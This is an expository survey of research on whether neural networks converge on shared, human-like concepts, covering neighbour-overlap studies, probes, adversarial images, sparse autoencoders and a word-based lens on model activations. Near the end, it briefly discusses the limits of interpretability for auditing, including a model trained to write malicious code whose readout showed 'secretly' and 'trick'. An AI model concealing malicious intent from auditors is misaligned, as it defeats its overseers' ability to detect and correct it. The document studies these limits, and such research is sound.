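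The tree, however, captures less global structure than it seems to. It always includes the link between each item and its nearest neighbour, and Shi's group found that about 88% of the links shared by two models' trees were of this kind. The other links, which join separate clusters, matched more often than expected by chance, but the rate of matching showed no clear trend with size. The tree therefore adds little evidence of global convergence beyond what neighbour overlap provides.

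The results on distances are more informative. You et al. put all distances on a common scale and kept the same neighbours, but reduced the credit for each neighbour when the models disagreed about its distance. If two distances differed by 10%, the neighbour kept 91% of its credit in the most lenient test, 39% in a stricter one and almost none in a third. The average neighbour score fell to 85.6%, 39.2% and 5.8% of its original value in these tests. This is roughly what one would expect if the distances to shared neighbours typically differed by 10 to 15%, so a finding that distances don't converge does not imply that they are unrelated.

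Some of the drop in the score is an automatic result of making the test stricter. More importantly, the score also rose less with model size as the test became stricter, for both neighbours and tree links. As models get larger, their groupings of items become more similar, but their precise distances between items converge much less.

Shi and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, two networks that learn the same relations through different contrastive objectives can agree on the order of all distances while one exaggerates the large ones. This doesn't describe the real vision and language models they tested. For a typical pair, allowing any curve that preserved the order of distances explained less than 0.2% more of the mismatch than a straight line did. The models must therefore disagree about the order too, and that order determines which item is the odd one out.

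### How fine the agreement is

Neighbour overlap also depends on the number of items tested. Shi's group used between 256 and 16,384 captioned pictures from the COCO image dataset. With k fixed at 10, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 in the smallest set to 0.0085 in the largest. In the largest set, a picture's two lists of ten neighbours shared fewer than 0.1 items on average.

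The chance level fell faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so overlap rose from about twice the chance level to about 14 times. Adding pictures makes each picture's ten nearest neighbours more similar to it, so overlap then depends on finer differences between pictures. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) had found a similar fall in overlap and inferred that models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to the finer scale of the test. When they increased the number of neighbours compared in proportion to the number of pictures, overlap stayed nearly constant.

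Even so, the absolute alignment scores are low. A vision model and a language model may both group a picture with street scenes rather than kitchens, but have almost no overlap in the ten street scenes they place closest to it.

### What language models agree on in sentences

A similarity score doesn't show which properties of the items produced it. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (October 2026), Wu and Khosla investigated this with 16 language models, from GPT-2 to recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. They used representational similarity analysis to compare how far apart each model places the same sentences.

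For ordinary web text, the average correlation was about 0.53 across all pairs of sentences, but only about 0.10 when each sentence was compared with just its nearest 0.5% of sentences. This is compatible with the result from Gröger and colleagues, which concerns how agreement grows with capability. Models can agree more on the broad layout than on the details even if only their agreement on the details is growing.

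Wu and Khosla then altered the sentences for one model and left them unchanged for the other. If the correlation falls, the match depended on the altered property. Swapping the roles in "The president advised the doctor", changing the sentence structure and reversing the order of events all made little difference. But changing whether a sentence affirmed or denied something, for example by replacing "nobody" with "a person", reduced the correlation from 0.43 to 0.18. In a separate test, paraphrasing lowered it only from 0.47 to 0.44, while scrambling the words lowered it to 0.22.

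The shared structure therefore seems to reflect what a sentence is about, and whether it is negated, more than who did what to whom. The models may still represent these roles. Wu and Khosla average each model's activations over all the words in a sentence, which could blur information about roles, but a probe might recover it. Replacing "nobody" changes the vocabulary, which might account for some of the effect of negation. However, the effect was smallest in the first layer and grew through the middle of the network, so the changed word is probably not the whole explanation.

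Some agreement between models doesn't depend on meaning. When both models received the same lists of invented words, the correlation was still 0.31. Network width is unlikely to explain this, because Gröger and colleagues found that the chance level of representational similarity analysis stays near zero at any width. The models may be responding in similar ways to spelling or length. A high similarity score between language models can therefore reflect a good deal besides shared concepts.

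### The same problem in comparisons with brains

Width can also distort comparisons between models and brains when researchers fit a linear map from activations to brain responses, as 22 of the 25 brain-scan studies in *Brain-Language Model Alignment* did. A wider model may predict brain activity better even if it has learned nothing about language, because an untrained network's activations still depend on the words it receives.

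Lin and colleagues found that the apparent benefit of model size weakened or reversed once they controlled for vector length. To do this, they compared each trained model with an untrained one of the same architecture and width, and counted only the brain activity that the trained model predicted beyond what the untrained one did. On this measure, the contribution of training may even have shrunk as models grew.

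The evidence is mixed. Antonello and colleagues found that each doubling of model size improved predictions of brain activity by about the same amount. They also found that wider vectors could make predictions worse if the model's performance had not improved, which suggests that greater width doesn't automatically improve predictions. Hosseini and colleagues found that training on 100 million words was enough for nearly maximal alignment, and training on billions added little.

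A trend in brain alignment is therefore hard to interpret without an untrained control. Raugel's group found a rise in alignment between the smallest and largest DINOv3 networks, but it is small enough that width might explain some of it. Width is less likely to explain the fall in neural predictivity among accurate vision networks, since extra width should normally help the linear map.

Odd-one-out accuracy is safer because its chance level doesn't depend on how many dimensions the vectors have, so adding dimensions can't by itself produce a rising trend. Choosing the best layer after seeing the scores can still inflate the result.

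### What agreement on neighbours would establish

If agreement on neighbours keeps growing with capability under better controls, that will be evidence for convergence. A vision model and a language model have different inputs and objectives, so if each model's categories followed only from its own task, there would be no obvious reason for their neighbours to match. But the match could still come from the human choices behind both the pictures and the text, rather than from the structure of the world.

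Two models can agree on neighbours without having the same concept, because they may group the same items for different reasons, as a person and a network can in the odd-one-out task. Their lists of neighbours for a cat may match until the test includes a hairless cat or a fur hat. The lists also don't show where either model draws the boundary of "cat".

Disagreement about neighbours would not show that two models' concepts differ, either. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress data and then reconstruct it. Each network had its own random starting weights and its own sample of training data. Under ordinary gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs met the standard for agreement on neighbours, however large the samples were. Yet with enough data, the paired networks kept almost the same information, and a linear map could convert one representation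 into the other. Penalising large weights was enough to make the pairs agree reliably on neighbours.

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem concerns whether one model's concept is a function of the other model's latents, which neighbour overlap tests only indirectly. A more direct test would be to fit a probe for a concept in one model, then use unrelated items to fit a map from the second model to the first. If the probe still identified the concept in the second model's mapped activations, including in unusual cases, that would be much better evidence that both models contain it. A related question for interpretability is whether individual features recur across models.

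To find out whether models that become less like people are converging on concepts of their own, researchers would need to compare the same networks with people and with one another. The studies of neighbour overlap did not include human judgments, so they can't show whether models that become less like people also become more like one another.

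## Telling the world's structure from human concepts

Close agreement among networks, and between networks and people, could still be weak evidence about the world's structure, because people produced nearly all the data the networks learned from. To judge the natural abstraction hypothesis, we need to know which concepts models and people share and why they share them.

### Four cases

| Who has the concept | Example | What it means for the hypothesis |
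|---|---|---|
| Models and people | "Cat", in most image models | Supports human-compatibility if the world is the cause, but not if the models copied people |
| Models only | Ideas that a chess program might develop without studying human games | Supports convergence if independent models share the concept and it works on new data. Otherwise it may be a quirk |
| People only | A rule that people grasp and networks miss | Counts against the hypothesis if capable models lack the concept despite having the relevant data |
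| Neither | Ultraviolet patterns on flowers, before anyone had instruments that could detect them | Leaves the hypothesis untouched, since learners need not have found every natural concept |

*People only* and *models only* can be hard to distinguish from a simple difference in skill. *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* (2022) shows one way to distinguish them. The paper paired tasks generated from abstract rules with "task metamers", which had matching statistics but no underlying rule. People did better than networks on the tasks with rules and worse on the metamers, so the networks seem to have learned patterns that merely accompany the rules. These networks date from 2022 or earlier, so the paper is more useful for its method than as a guide to what current models lack.

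### The shared-data objection

*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) uses the biological idea of an Umwelt to argue that shared concepts may come from shared human data and purposes. An animal's Umwelt is the part of the world it can sense, understand and act on. A bee sees ultraviolet light but not red, for example, so its Umwelt includes patterns on flowers that people can't see.

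Bosch and colleagues argue that most networks have a human Umwelt, the world as humans experience it. The networks are trained on pictures people took of human surroundings, either to recognize categories people named or to meet the objective of a method designed for human purposes. Their architectures also borrow from the human visual system. Agreement between such networks and human brains may show only that researchers have sampled a small group of similar learners.

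According to the paper, a few representations may be universal. For example, sight, touch, whiskers and echolocation can all detect a solid obstacle. But the paper argues that most differences between learners are probably useful adaptations, whereas on the Platonic view they are errors that better learners outgrow. Mantis shrimp have sixteen types of light receptor and people have three, but this difference doesn't mean that either animal's vision is defective.

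This is a good argument against the claim that all capable systems end up with the same representations. It is weaker against versions of the natural abstraction hypothesis in which each learner uses only part of a common pool of abstractions, because those versions also allow such differences.

Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, point out that representations can agree even on concepts that refer to nothing real. Dragons don't exist, but the English word "dragon" lies close to "serpent" and "monster" in a language model's representations, and its Portuguese equivalent lies close to the Portuguese words for the same things. Pictures of dragons likewise lie close to pictures of serpents and monsters. Ramidi and Scharp's explanation is that things that occur together in human experience also occur together in what people write and draw, and models learn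 those patterns.

How hot something feels also depends on the state of the human body. If you warm one hand and cool the other, then put both in room-temperature water, the water will feel cold to the warmed hand and hot to the cooled one, even though its temperature is the same for both.

### How selection changes what models learn

*Reality and Practice* makes a related point about the mathematics of the Platonic representation hypothesis. In the formal argument by Huh's group, models trained by contrasting related and unrelated items converge on a measure of how often things occur together, called pointwise mutual information:

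PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

It is zero when a and b occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive when they occur together more often. But the probabilities describe the data, and people influence them by choosing what to record.

Suppose that of 10,000 moments in a town's kitchens, 100 include a cake, 100 include lit candles and 5 include both. Cakes and candles occur together five times as often as chance predicts, so their PMI is log 5, or about 1.6. People photograph 1,000 of these moments: all 5 with both, 5 with only a cake, 5 with only candles and 985 with neither. In the photographs, cakes and candles occur together 50 times as often as chance predicts, and their PMI is about 3.9.

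Many different models could learn the higher figure from these photographs. They would agree with one another and with anyone who knew the kitchens only from the album, but all would overestimate how closely cakes and candles go together.

The formal argument avoids this problem by assuming that observations correspond one-to-one with events in the world. In that case, pictures, text and sound all have the same PMI. But as Ramidi and Scharp object, much writing and many pictures aren't observations of the world.

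### Regularities that people don't choose

The objection shows only that human selection could produce the agreement. People choose what to film, but they don't choose how those things behave. A dog's legs move with its body, near objects hide far ones, and a dropped cup falls. A model that has to predict the next frame must learn these regularities, whoever held the camera. Text also carries some of them, since people usually write that a cup fell before they write that it broke.

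Researchers could test this reply by training one model on ordinary videos and another on the same videos with the frames in random order. Both models would see the same human-selected footage, so any concept that only the first model learned would have to depend on how things change over time. The test would be less clear for text, because the order of a story is partly the writer's choice.

Researchers can also compare human concepts with something other than human records. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study of thousands of odorous substances and the words people use for them, such as "citrus" and "woody". Chemically similar substances tended to have similar descriptions. A classifier that used only chemical properties scored 0.7 to 0.8 at predicting the descriptions, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Nobody chose the chemistry to suit human interests, so this is better evidence that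 human categories reflect the world's structure than a match between photographs and captions would be. But the categories also depend on the human nose, and a dog might group the same substances differently.

The hypothesis depends on how much of a shared concept would remain if different learners had collected the data for different purposes. No existing test measures this directly, but several can rule out some alternatives.

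### Recovering human concepts with a linear probe

Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted linear probes to people's odd-one-out choices. The best networks, which all reached 60% to 61.5% accuracy, were those trained on captioned pictures and one very large classifier trained on JFT-3B, a private collection of labelled pictures.

Guessing gives 33.3% accuracy and the noise ceiling is 67.2%, so the useful range is only 33.9 points. A network with 60% accuracy has covered 79% of that range ((60 − 33.3) / 33.9).

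| | Odd-one-out accuracy | Share of the range above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3% | 0% |
| Best networks after probing | 60–61.5% | 79–83% |
| VICE | 64% | About 90% |
| Noise ceiling | 67.2% | 100% |

VICE is a model of human judgments fitted directly to people's choices. It can't process pictures and works only for objects that appear in those choices, so its score shows roughly how well a good summary of the human data can do. The best networks score about nine-tenths of the way from chance to VICE.

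The probes also improved agreement with two other sets of judgments, in which different people arranged pictures on a screen. The probes were not fitted to these judgments, so they seem to reflect something more general than one group's habits on one task.

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested which concepts the networks captured by taking only the triplets that VICE predicted correctly and sorting them by the dimension that best explained the choice. Food and animals were easy to recover from the networks, but sports-related and royal objects were much harder, especially from networks trained on ImageNet.

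Networks may recover sports and royalty less well than food and animals because sports and royalty explain fewer human choices, and less important dimensions were generally harder to recover. The gap therefore doesn't show that networks learn natural categories and miss cultural ones. The models trained on captioned pictures and the JFT-3B classifier did much better on sports than other networks, so the concept can be learned from enough varied, human-made data. Captions aren't essential, because the JFT-3B classifier learned from labels.

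Probing is evidence that models and people share concepts, at least for the broad categories that most affect people's choices. Its main weakness is that it doesn't show why they share them. A probe could recover "royal" equally well whether the network had discovered the category itself or learned it from captions.

A failed probe is also ambiguous, because Muttenthaler's group tried only linear maps. A commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* gives an example of what such a map can miss. If you draw dots from two groups on a sheet and smoothly warp the sheet until the groups no longer form visible clusters, no straight line will separate them, but someone who worked out the warp could still tell fairly well which group each dot came from.

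### Present and prominent concepts

A concept is *present* in a network if some reasonable method can recover it, and *prominent* if it strongly affects which items the network treats as similar. Suppose a network gives each object two numbers, one for whether it is an animal and one for how brown it is. A brown cat is (1, 3), a white dog is (1, 0) and a brown teapot is (0, 3). The cat is 1 unit from the teapot and 3 units from the dog, so the dog is the odd one out. If we multiply the first number by 5, the cat is 5 units from the teapot and still 3 from the dog, so the teapot becomes the odd one out. The multiplication made "animal" prominent, but the concept was already present. The natural abstraction hypothesis requires only that concepts be present.

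Ordinary training does little to determine how prominent a concept is in a network's representations. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues, 2023) notes that a network can sort pictures into 1,000 categories however it arranges those categories internally. The training objective requires it to separate tabby cats from raccoons, but not to place tabby cats nearer to other cats than to raccoons.

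The paper tests how much a network has to change for human categories to become prominent. A linear map fitted freely to human choices does a lot of damage. Only 12.2% of the 50,000 test pictures keep their nearest neighbour. The researchers therefore fitted a second map, called gLocal, with two further penalties. In simplified form:

total loss = (1 − α) × mismatch with human choices + α × change in local similarities + λ × distance from a uniform rescaling

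The weight α sets how strongly the map must preserve similarities between close neighbours, and λ penalises changes other than stretching the whole space equally. With this map, 76.3% of pictures kept their nearest neighbour, and agreement with people was only slightly lower than with the free map. The network's representation could therefore take on the broad human arrangement and keep most of its fine detail. This suggests that the human categories were mostly present already and only needed to be emphasised.

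The gLocal map also made it easier to learn new categories from a few examples and to detect unusual pictures, while the free map made both harder. This is modest evidence that human categories reflect the world, since giving more weight to arbitrary categories shouldn't help with other tasks. The evidence is only modest because these tasks also used categories that people had defined, such as groups of related ImageNet classes.

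### Searching for disagreements

Probes measure agreement on ordinary pictures. Optimisation pressure is a harder test, because it searches for pictures on which two concepts differ.

An adversarial attack can slightly alter a photograph of an apple so that a network classifies it as a toaster, while people still see an apple with a little noise. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* interprets this to mean that the network's "toaster" concept never quite matched the human one, although the two agreed on natural photographs. Even without an attacker, searching for the picture that a classifier scores as most apple-like produces one that doesn't look much like an apple. A system that selects actions by a learned value could have the same problem.

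Researchers reverse this procedure to make model metamers. They start with an unrelated image, often noise, and change it until a layer of the network responds exactly as it does to, say, a photograph of a cat. If people can't recognise a cat in the new image, the layer must be insensitive to something people need to recognise one. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather et al., 2023) used this method and found that networks and people are insensitive to different things. Bosch and colleagues cite the work as evidence that networks also differ from one another.

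That second difference matters for the *models only* case. If one network classifies an image as a cat and independently trained networks do too, they may share a concept that people lack. If only the first network does, it has probably learned a quirk.

Training can change how a network fails. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, combined several versions of each picture at different resolutions. To make these versions, the method shrinks the picture to several sizes, enlarges each copy, and adds random noise before and after enlarging, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024). It also combines predictions from several layers of the network, using a rule designed to limit the influence of any one layer.

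Attacks on the resulting networks produced changes that make sense to people. One attack turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and reusing the cloud's white as snow. Another turned an elephant into a dinosaur by making it green and giving it spikes. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* concludes that networks can learn human-like concepts of mountains and elephants from internet pictures, but only if something forces them to be consistent across scales.

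Defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis can instead argue that consistency across scales reflects a fact about objects as well as a feature of human vision, since an elephant is still an elephant when it walks away and appears smaller. On this reading of the result, ordinary classifiers had not learned part of the world's structure, and the extra constraint helped them learn it. Researchers could test between the two readings by checking whether networks that learn from video, or by moving around, acquire the same consistency without anyone building it in.

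The examples are striking but limited. Most attacks follow the gradient, the direction of change that most affects the network's answer. Random noise can hide that direction, so an attack may fail even though the network is still easy to fool. We shouldn't treat the method as robust unless it withstands attacks designed to get around the noise. Knowing the target also makes it easy to see a dinosaur in a green elephant. A better test would ask people who didn't know the target what the altered picture was starting to resemble.

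These searches show that ordinary classifiers share the concept with people only approximately. But a search will find some disagreement between almost any two imperfect learners, so a single failure is weak evidence of how much of the concept they share. The kind of failure is more informative, especially if it persists across architectures.

### Dimensions that recur across networks

A feature that appears in many different networks is less likely to be an accident of one network's training. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, looked for such features in 162 vision networks. For each network, they calculated the similarity between every pair of 22,248 THINGS pictures, then summarised those similarities with 50 dimensions, much like the dimensions fitted to human choices.

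The researchers matched the dimensions of each pair of networks one to one. A dimension's universality score is its average similarity to its counterparts in the other 161 networks, corrected for chance by shuffling the pictures. A score of 1 means the same dimension recurs in every network, and 0 means it matches no better than chance. The highest score was 0.54, so even the most widely shared dimensions varied a good deal between networks.

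People then judged what the pictures with the highest values on each of 1,059 representative dimensions had in common. They could identify no pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with only 4% of the most universal ones. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% grouped objects at least partly by meaning.

The study found few alien concepts, meaning dimensions that many networks share but people find hard to interpret. Most of the uninterpretable dimensions look like quirks of particular networks. The method could have missed alien concepts, however, because it used pictures of everyday objects and only 50 broad dimensions per network.

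Mahner and colleagues next used the dimensions to predict the responses of neurons in the monkey inferotemporal cortex. The more universal half of each network's dimensions predicted these responses better than the less universal half. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) and *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks* (Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) had already reported that structure shared between networks fits human visual cortex better than structure specific to one network.

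The result was similar for human odd-one-out choices. The universal half of a network's 50 dimensions predicted these choices with 42% accuracy and the other half with 37%, which is about 26% and 11% of the way from chance to the noise ceiling. The universal dimensions are therefore clearly more human-like, but even they capture only a small part of how people choose.

On average, removing a less universal dimension changed a network's similarity structure about as much as removing a universal one. A network can therefore share its most human-like features with other networks while much of its similarity structure depends on features specific to it.

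These findings support the case in which models and people share concepts, and they make quirks of a single network an unlikely explanation. They don't answer the shared-data objection, because "universal" means common to 162 networks that mostly learned from human pictures for human purposes. The more specialised networks in the study suggest that this matters:

- A network trained only on faces had a universality score of 0.056, compared with 0.102 to 0.106 for similar networks trained on varied objects.
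- In a group of 25 networks with the same architecture and pictures but different tasks, average scores by type of task ranged from 0.05 to 0.12, well below the median of 0.22 for the whole collection. Within that group, networks that learned to classify objects and scenes had the most universal dimensions.
- Further training on human similarity judgments increased universality in eight of nine networks.

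Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality, and neither size nor ImageNet accuracy predicted it. That conclusion is fair for the collection as a whole, but if learning from people moves a network closer to the others, human influence may be part of what they have in common. A stronger test would include many networks trained on data that people did little to select, on tasks where human categories don't help.

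### Monkeys, children and the Tsimane

Comparisons with other animals and across cultures can separate causes that a typical study of adults in rich countries mixes together. If monkeys share a concept with people, the concept doesn't require language. If people with very different ways of life share it, the habits of one culture probably don't explain it.

*Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* compares more than 200 trained networks with macaques, American adults and children, and the Tsimane, an Indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon. All did match-to-sample tasks, choosing the picture that goes with a given one. The three tasks tested, in order of increasing abstraction, visual and semantic similarity, the regularity of shapes, and relations between things.

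As the tasks became more abstract, both networks and monkeys made choices less like those of human adults. Yet the networks' internal similarity structures partly resembled those of every human group. The paper suggests that networks that don't behave like people may resemble earlier stages of human development or evolution. How closely the networks matched people depended on their architecture, size, training and whether they had learned from language.

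This is evidence that models and people share a concept of similarity between objects, and that the concept probably doesn't depend on language or one culture. For relations, the result is closer to the *people only* case. Relational concepts may need language or schooling, or the networks may just never have had to learn them.

The weakness is that failures can look alike for different reasons. A monkey that doesn't understand the task and a network that lacks the concept will both differ from human adults. If the monkey and the network represented an earlier stage of human thought, they should make the same mistakes as each other and as young children, not just a similar number of mistakes.

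Monkeys are also our close relatives, with similar eyes, hands and social lives. Agreement with them rules out language as a necessary cause, but it could still come from the biology we share. An octopus or a bee would be a stricter test. The human groups may also differ in ways that these tasks don't test. Bosch and colleagues note that people from different cultures can experience different visual illusions, and that languages divide up meanings differently.

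### Verdicts on "animal" and "royal"

"Animal" is a good candidate for a concept that models and people share because of how the world is structured. Probes recover it easily from many networks. The more universal dimensions also represent categories of this kind, and they help predict the responses of monkey neurons. People photograph animals out of proportion to their numbers, but animals move by themselves, have similar body parts and react to what is around them regardless of how often they are photographed. A learner that ignored these regularities would predict its surroundings badly.

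The evidence is weaker for the exact boundaries of the concept "animal". Small changes to a picture can make an ordinary classifier mistake an animal for something else, and people may disagree about whether a sponge or a coral is an animal. So the broad category is probably natural, but a particular network's version may be unreliable in unusual cases. This judgment would change if capable networks trained on video that people had not selected failed to develop a similar category.

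By contrast, people group crowns, thrones and sceptres as "royal" because of their connection to monarchy. Little about their shape or material would lead a learner to the same group without information about monarchy. Networks trained on ImageNet represent the category poorly. If networks trained on broader human data represent it better, the most likely reason is that people group these objects in their pictures, labels and captions.

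The concept "royal" is best seen as one that models and people share because models learn from people. It still isn't arbitrary, because crowns and thrones do occur together where there are monarchs, and knowing why would help someone predict a coronation.

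## What the evidence permits in interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network computes by examining its activations. Much of their work consists of finding features, which are usually directions in the space of activations, and naming them. If a direction responds to crowns, thrones and sceptres, a researcher will probably label it "royal". Relying on such labels involves three assumptions, which need different parts of the natural abstraction hypothesis:

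- *Features can have human names.* This needs human-compatibility. It also needs abstractability, because a model with as many features as its inputs have details would leave too many to name.
- *A name found in one model carries over to another.* This needs only convergence. Two models could share a feature that no person has a word for, and someone who had worked out what it did in one would have a good idea of what it did in the other.
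- *Naming gets easier as models grow, or at least no harder.* This needs both convergence and human-compatibility to hold in models more capable than today's. On Olah's curve, it fails once concepts become alien.

Naming features also depends on the pool of concepts being roughly discrete, which Erik and colleagues listed as a separate claim. If there were many equally good ways to divide a model's activations into features, two researchers could each name every feature and end up with different lists.

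### What an autoencoder can miss

A linear probe fitted to labelled examples may find a concept that contributes little to a network's activations, but researchers must already have the concept in mind. To find out what else the network represents, they need an unsupervised method, which works without labels. Sparse autoencoders are a common choice.

As Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe it, an encoder turns each activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and a decoder reconstructs the original vector from that list. *BehaviorBox* (2025), which uses an autoencoder to find where language models differ in performance, gives the two steps as:

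f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = f W_dec + b_dec

Here x is the activation vector, x̂ is its reconstruction, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f is the strength of one candidate feature, and the matching row of W_dec is that feature's direction. Training reduces the distance between x and x̂. One way to keep f sparse is to add a penalty on its entries:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ f_i

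Another version, TopK, keeps only the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Neither version rewards features for matching human concepts.

Suppose a network represents pets with three numbers, which encode being an animal, being a cat and being a dog. A cat is (1, 1, 0) and a dog is (1, 0, 1). An autoencoder with a feature for each number reconstructs the cat by activating "animal" and "cat" at strength 1, so the penalty is 2λ. An autoencoder with only two features, one pointing at the cat and one at the dog, reconstructs the cat equally well with a single feature at strength √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. The second autoencoder has the lower loss but no "animal" feature, even though a probe that reads the first number would identify both pets as animals.

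A sparse autoencoder can split "animal" into separate features for cats and dogs. If it had fewer features than there were species, it might instead merge several species into one feature. It can also leave out a weak concept. Suppose being royal adds only 0.1 to an activation. Ignoring it raises the squared error by 0.01, while representing it in full would add 0.03 to the sparsity penalty when λ is 0.3, so the total loss is lower without it.

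Real autoencoders split concepts too. Paulo and Belrose describe earlier work in which a general feature in a small autoencoder split into several specific ones in a larger autoencoder. Sometimes the general feature remains but doesn't activate on some of the cases it should cover. For example, an autoencoder may have one feature for words that start with L and another for "lion", and the first may then not activate on "lion".

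### Two autoencoders trained on one model

Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They then paired each of the 32,768 features in one autoencoder with a feature in the other to make the paired directions as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

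By this standard, the autoencoders shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each shared only 30%. The drop may not be due to model size, because adding features to the Pythia autoencoders also reduced the overlap. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others.

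People could make sense of many of the unshared features. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its nearest counterpart in the other autoencoder responded to fragments of words, and the cosine similarity between their directions was only 0.10. But on average, features that recurred across more runs were easier to describe.

These results limit what autoencoders can reveal about convergence between models, but they aren't evidence against it, since both autoencoders in each pair were trained on the same model. If two autoencoders trained on one model share 30% of their features, autoencoders trained on two models with identical concepts might share no more. A low overlap between models would then be uninformative unless it were compared with the overlap between repeated runs on each model.

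The share of features that recur across starting weights also depends on the type of autoencoder. Earlier studies of GPT-2 used smaller autoencoders, with the penalty on f instead of TopK, and found that more than 90% of features were shared. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that this kind of autoencoder is more stable. They also warn that giving autoencoders the same starting weights can make agreement misleadingly high. Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders from Google DeepMind, used the same starting weights throughout, which probably helped another group match features between layers.

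A second autoencoder run on the same model would probably find interpretable features that the first run missed. An autoencoder's list of features therefore doesn't support conclusions that require a complete list, such as that the model will never lie, which some researchers had hoped to establish. Finding a feature is some evidence that the model represents a concept, but failing to find one is weak evidence that it doesn't.

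There is less evidence on whether features recur in different models. The closest test is Mahner and colleagues' comparison of vision networks. It used only 50 broad dimensions per network, so it can't show whether the many narrow features in a language model recur.

### Starting from the names

Instead of finding features and then naming them, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) starts from a model's vocabulary. For each word or word fragment, a method called the Jacobian lens finds the direction in an intermediate layer that makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later in the text. The calculation uses a matrix J for each layer:

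J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

h(t) is the layer's activation at position t, and h_final(t′) is the last layer's activation at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in h(t) would alter h_final(t′). Averaging over 1,000 prompts removes most of what is specific to one sentence. Multiplying J by the model's output matrix, which scores possible next words, gives one direction per word. The paper uses "J-space" for the set of activations that can be produced by combining a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25.

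Gurnee and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. When the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the lens readout, though neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word. Replacing the "spider" component of the activations with an "ant" component changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts of this kind, a similar swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

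The names in the readout therefore describe something these models use in reasoning, and on this small sample they worked at least as well in the larger models. But the names carry over between models partly because researchers calculate new directions for each model and attach them to words, so the results don't show that "spider" is the same feature in all three. The models also come from one company and probably have similar training. Hugging Face's *J-Space* applies the method to an open model outside that family, in a small example.

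The method can show that a model reasons with some human concepts, but it can't establish that all of the model's concepts are human-compatible, because every direction it finds has a human word attached. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that fit into a single vocabulary item. A concept without a word would be missing from the readout or would appear as an odd mixture of related words.

### How much remains unnamed

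The J-space accounts for little of the model's activity. At every layer, it explained at most 10% of the variation in activations beyond what random directions explained. Even for the model's representation of a single named concept, only about 6–7% of the variation typically lay inside the J-space.

The size of an activation is a poor guide to what it does, so we can't infer that people are unable to name 90% of the computation. Gurnee and colleagues fitted probes for unspoken intermediate concepts, such as China in a question about an unnamed country, and split each probe's direction into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials. Swapping the much larger outside part did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers held the J-space part fixed.

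Some tasks hardly depended on the J-space. The researchers removed the ten strongest word directions at each position, except for words the model was about to output. When they did this across the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step reasoning fell to nearly zero. Scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions and on judging a text's sentiment barely changed. Anthropic says the J-space is not involved in most of what the model does, including fluent speech, simple facts and grammar.

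In one test, researchers gave a model a Spanish passage and replaced the model's internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". The model then reported that the passage was in French and, when asked to name an author who wrote in that language, gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" had appeared in the readout about equally often in all these tasks, so reading it would have correctly identified the concept but not shown what the model was using to write.

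Much of what lies outside the J-space may have other kinds of names. Most autoencoder features lie outside it, and the paper describes these as mainly low-level features for syntax and bookkeeping. Linguists have terms for much of syntax. But researchers' labels for autoencoder features are often loose. Paulo and Belrose tested how well automatically written descriptions separated passages that activated a feature from passages that didn't. The average score was 0.72, compared with about 0.5 for guessing, and a quarter of the descriptions scored below 0.62.

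Nobody has used such results to estimate what share of a model's computation people can't name, and it isn't clear what unit the estimate would use. The partial view is still useful for auditing a model. In a model trained to write malicious code, the readout contained "secretly" and "trick". A readout without such words would be much less informative, because so much processing happens outside the J-space.

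### Chess concepts that people could learn

Language models learn from human text, so finding human concepts in them is weak evidence that they would have developed those concepts without it. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without training on human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) fitted linear probes to each layer at many stages of training for a large set of human chess concepts, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. The probes used 100,000 positions from human games. Many concepts were hard to recover from the untrained network and became much easier to recover as it learned.

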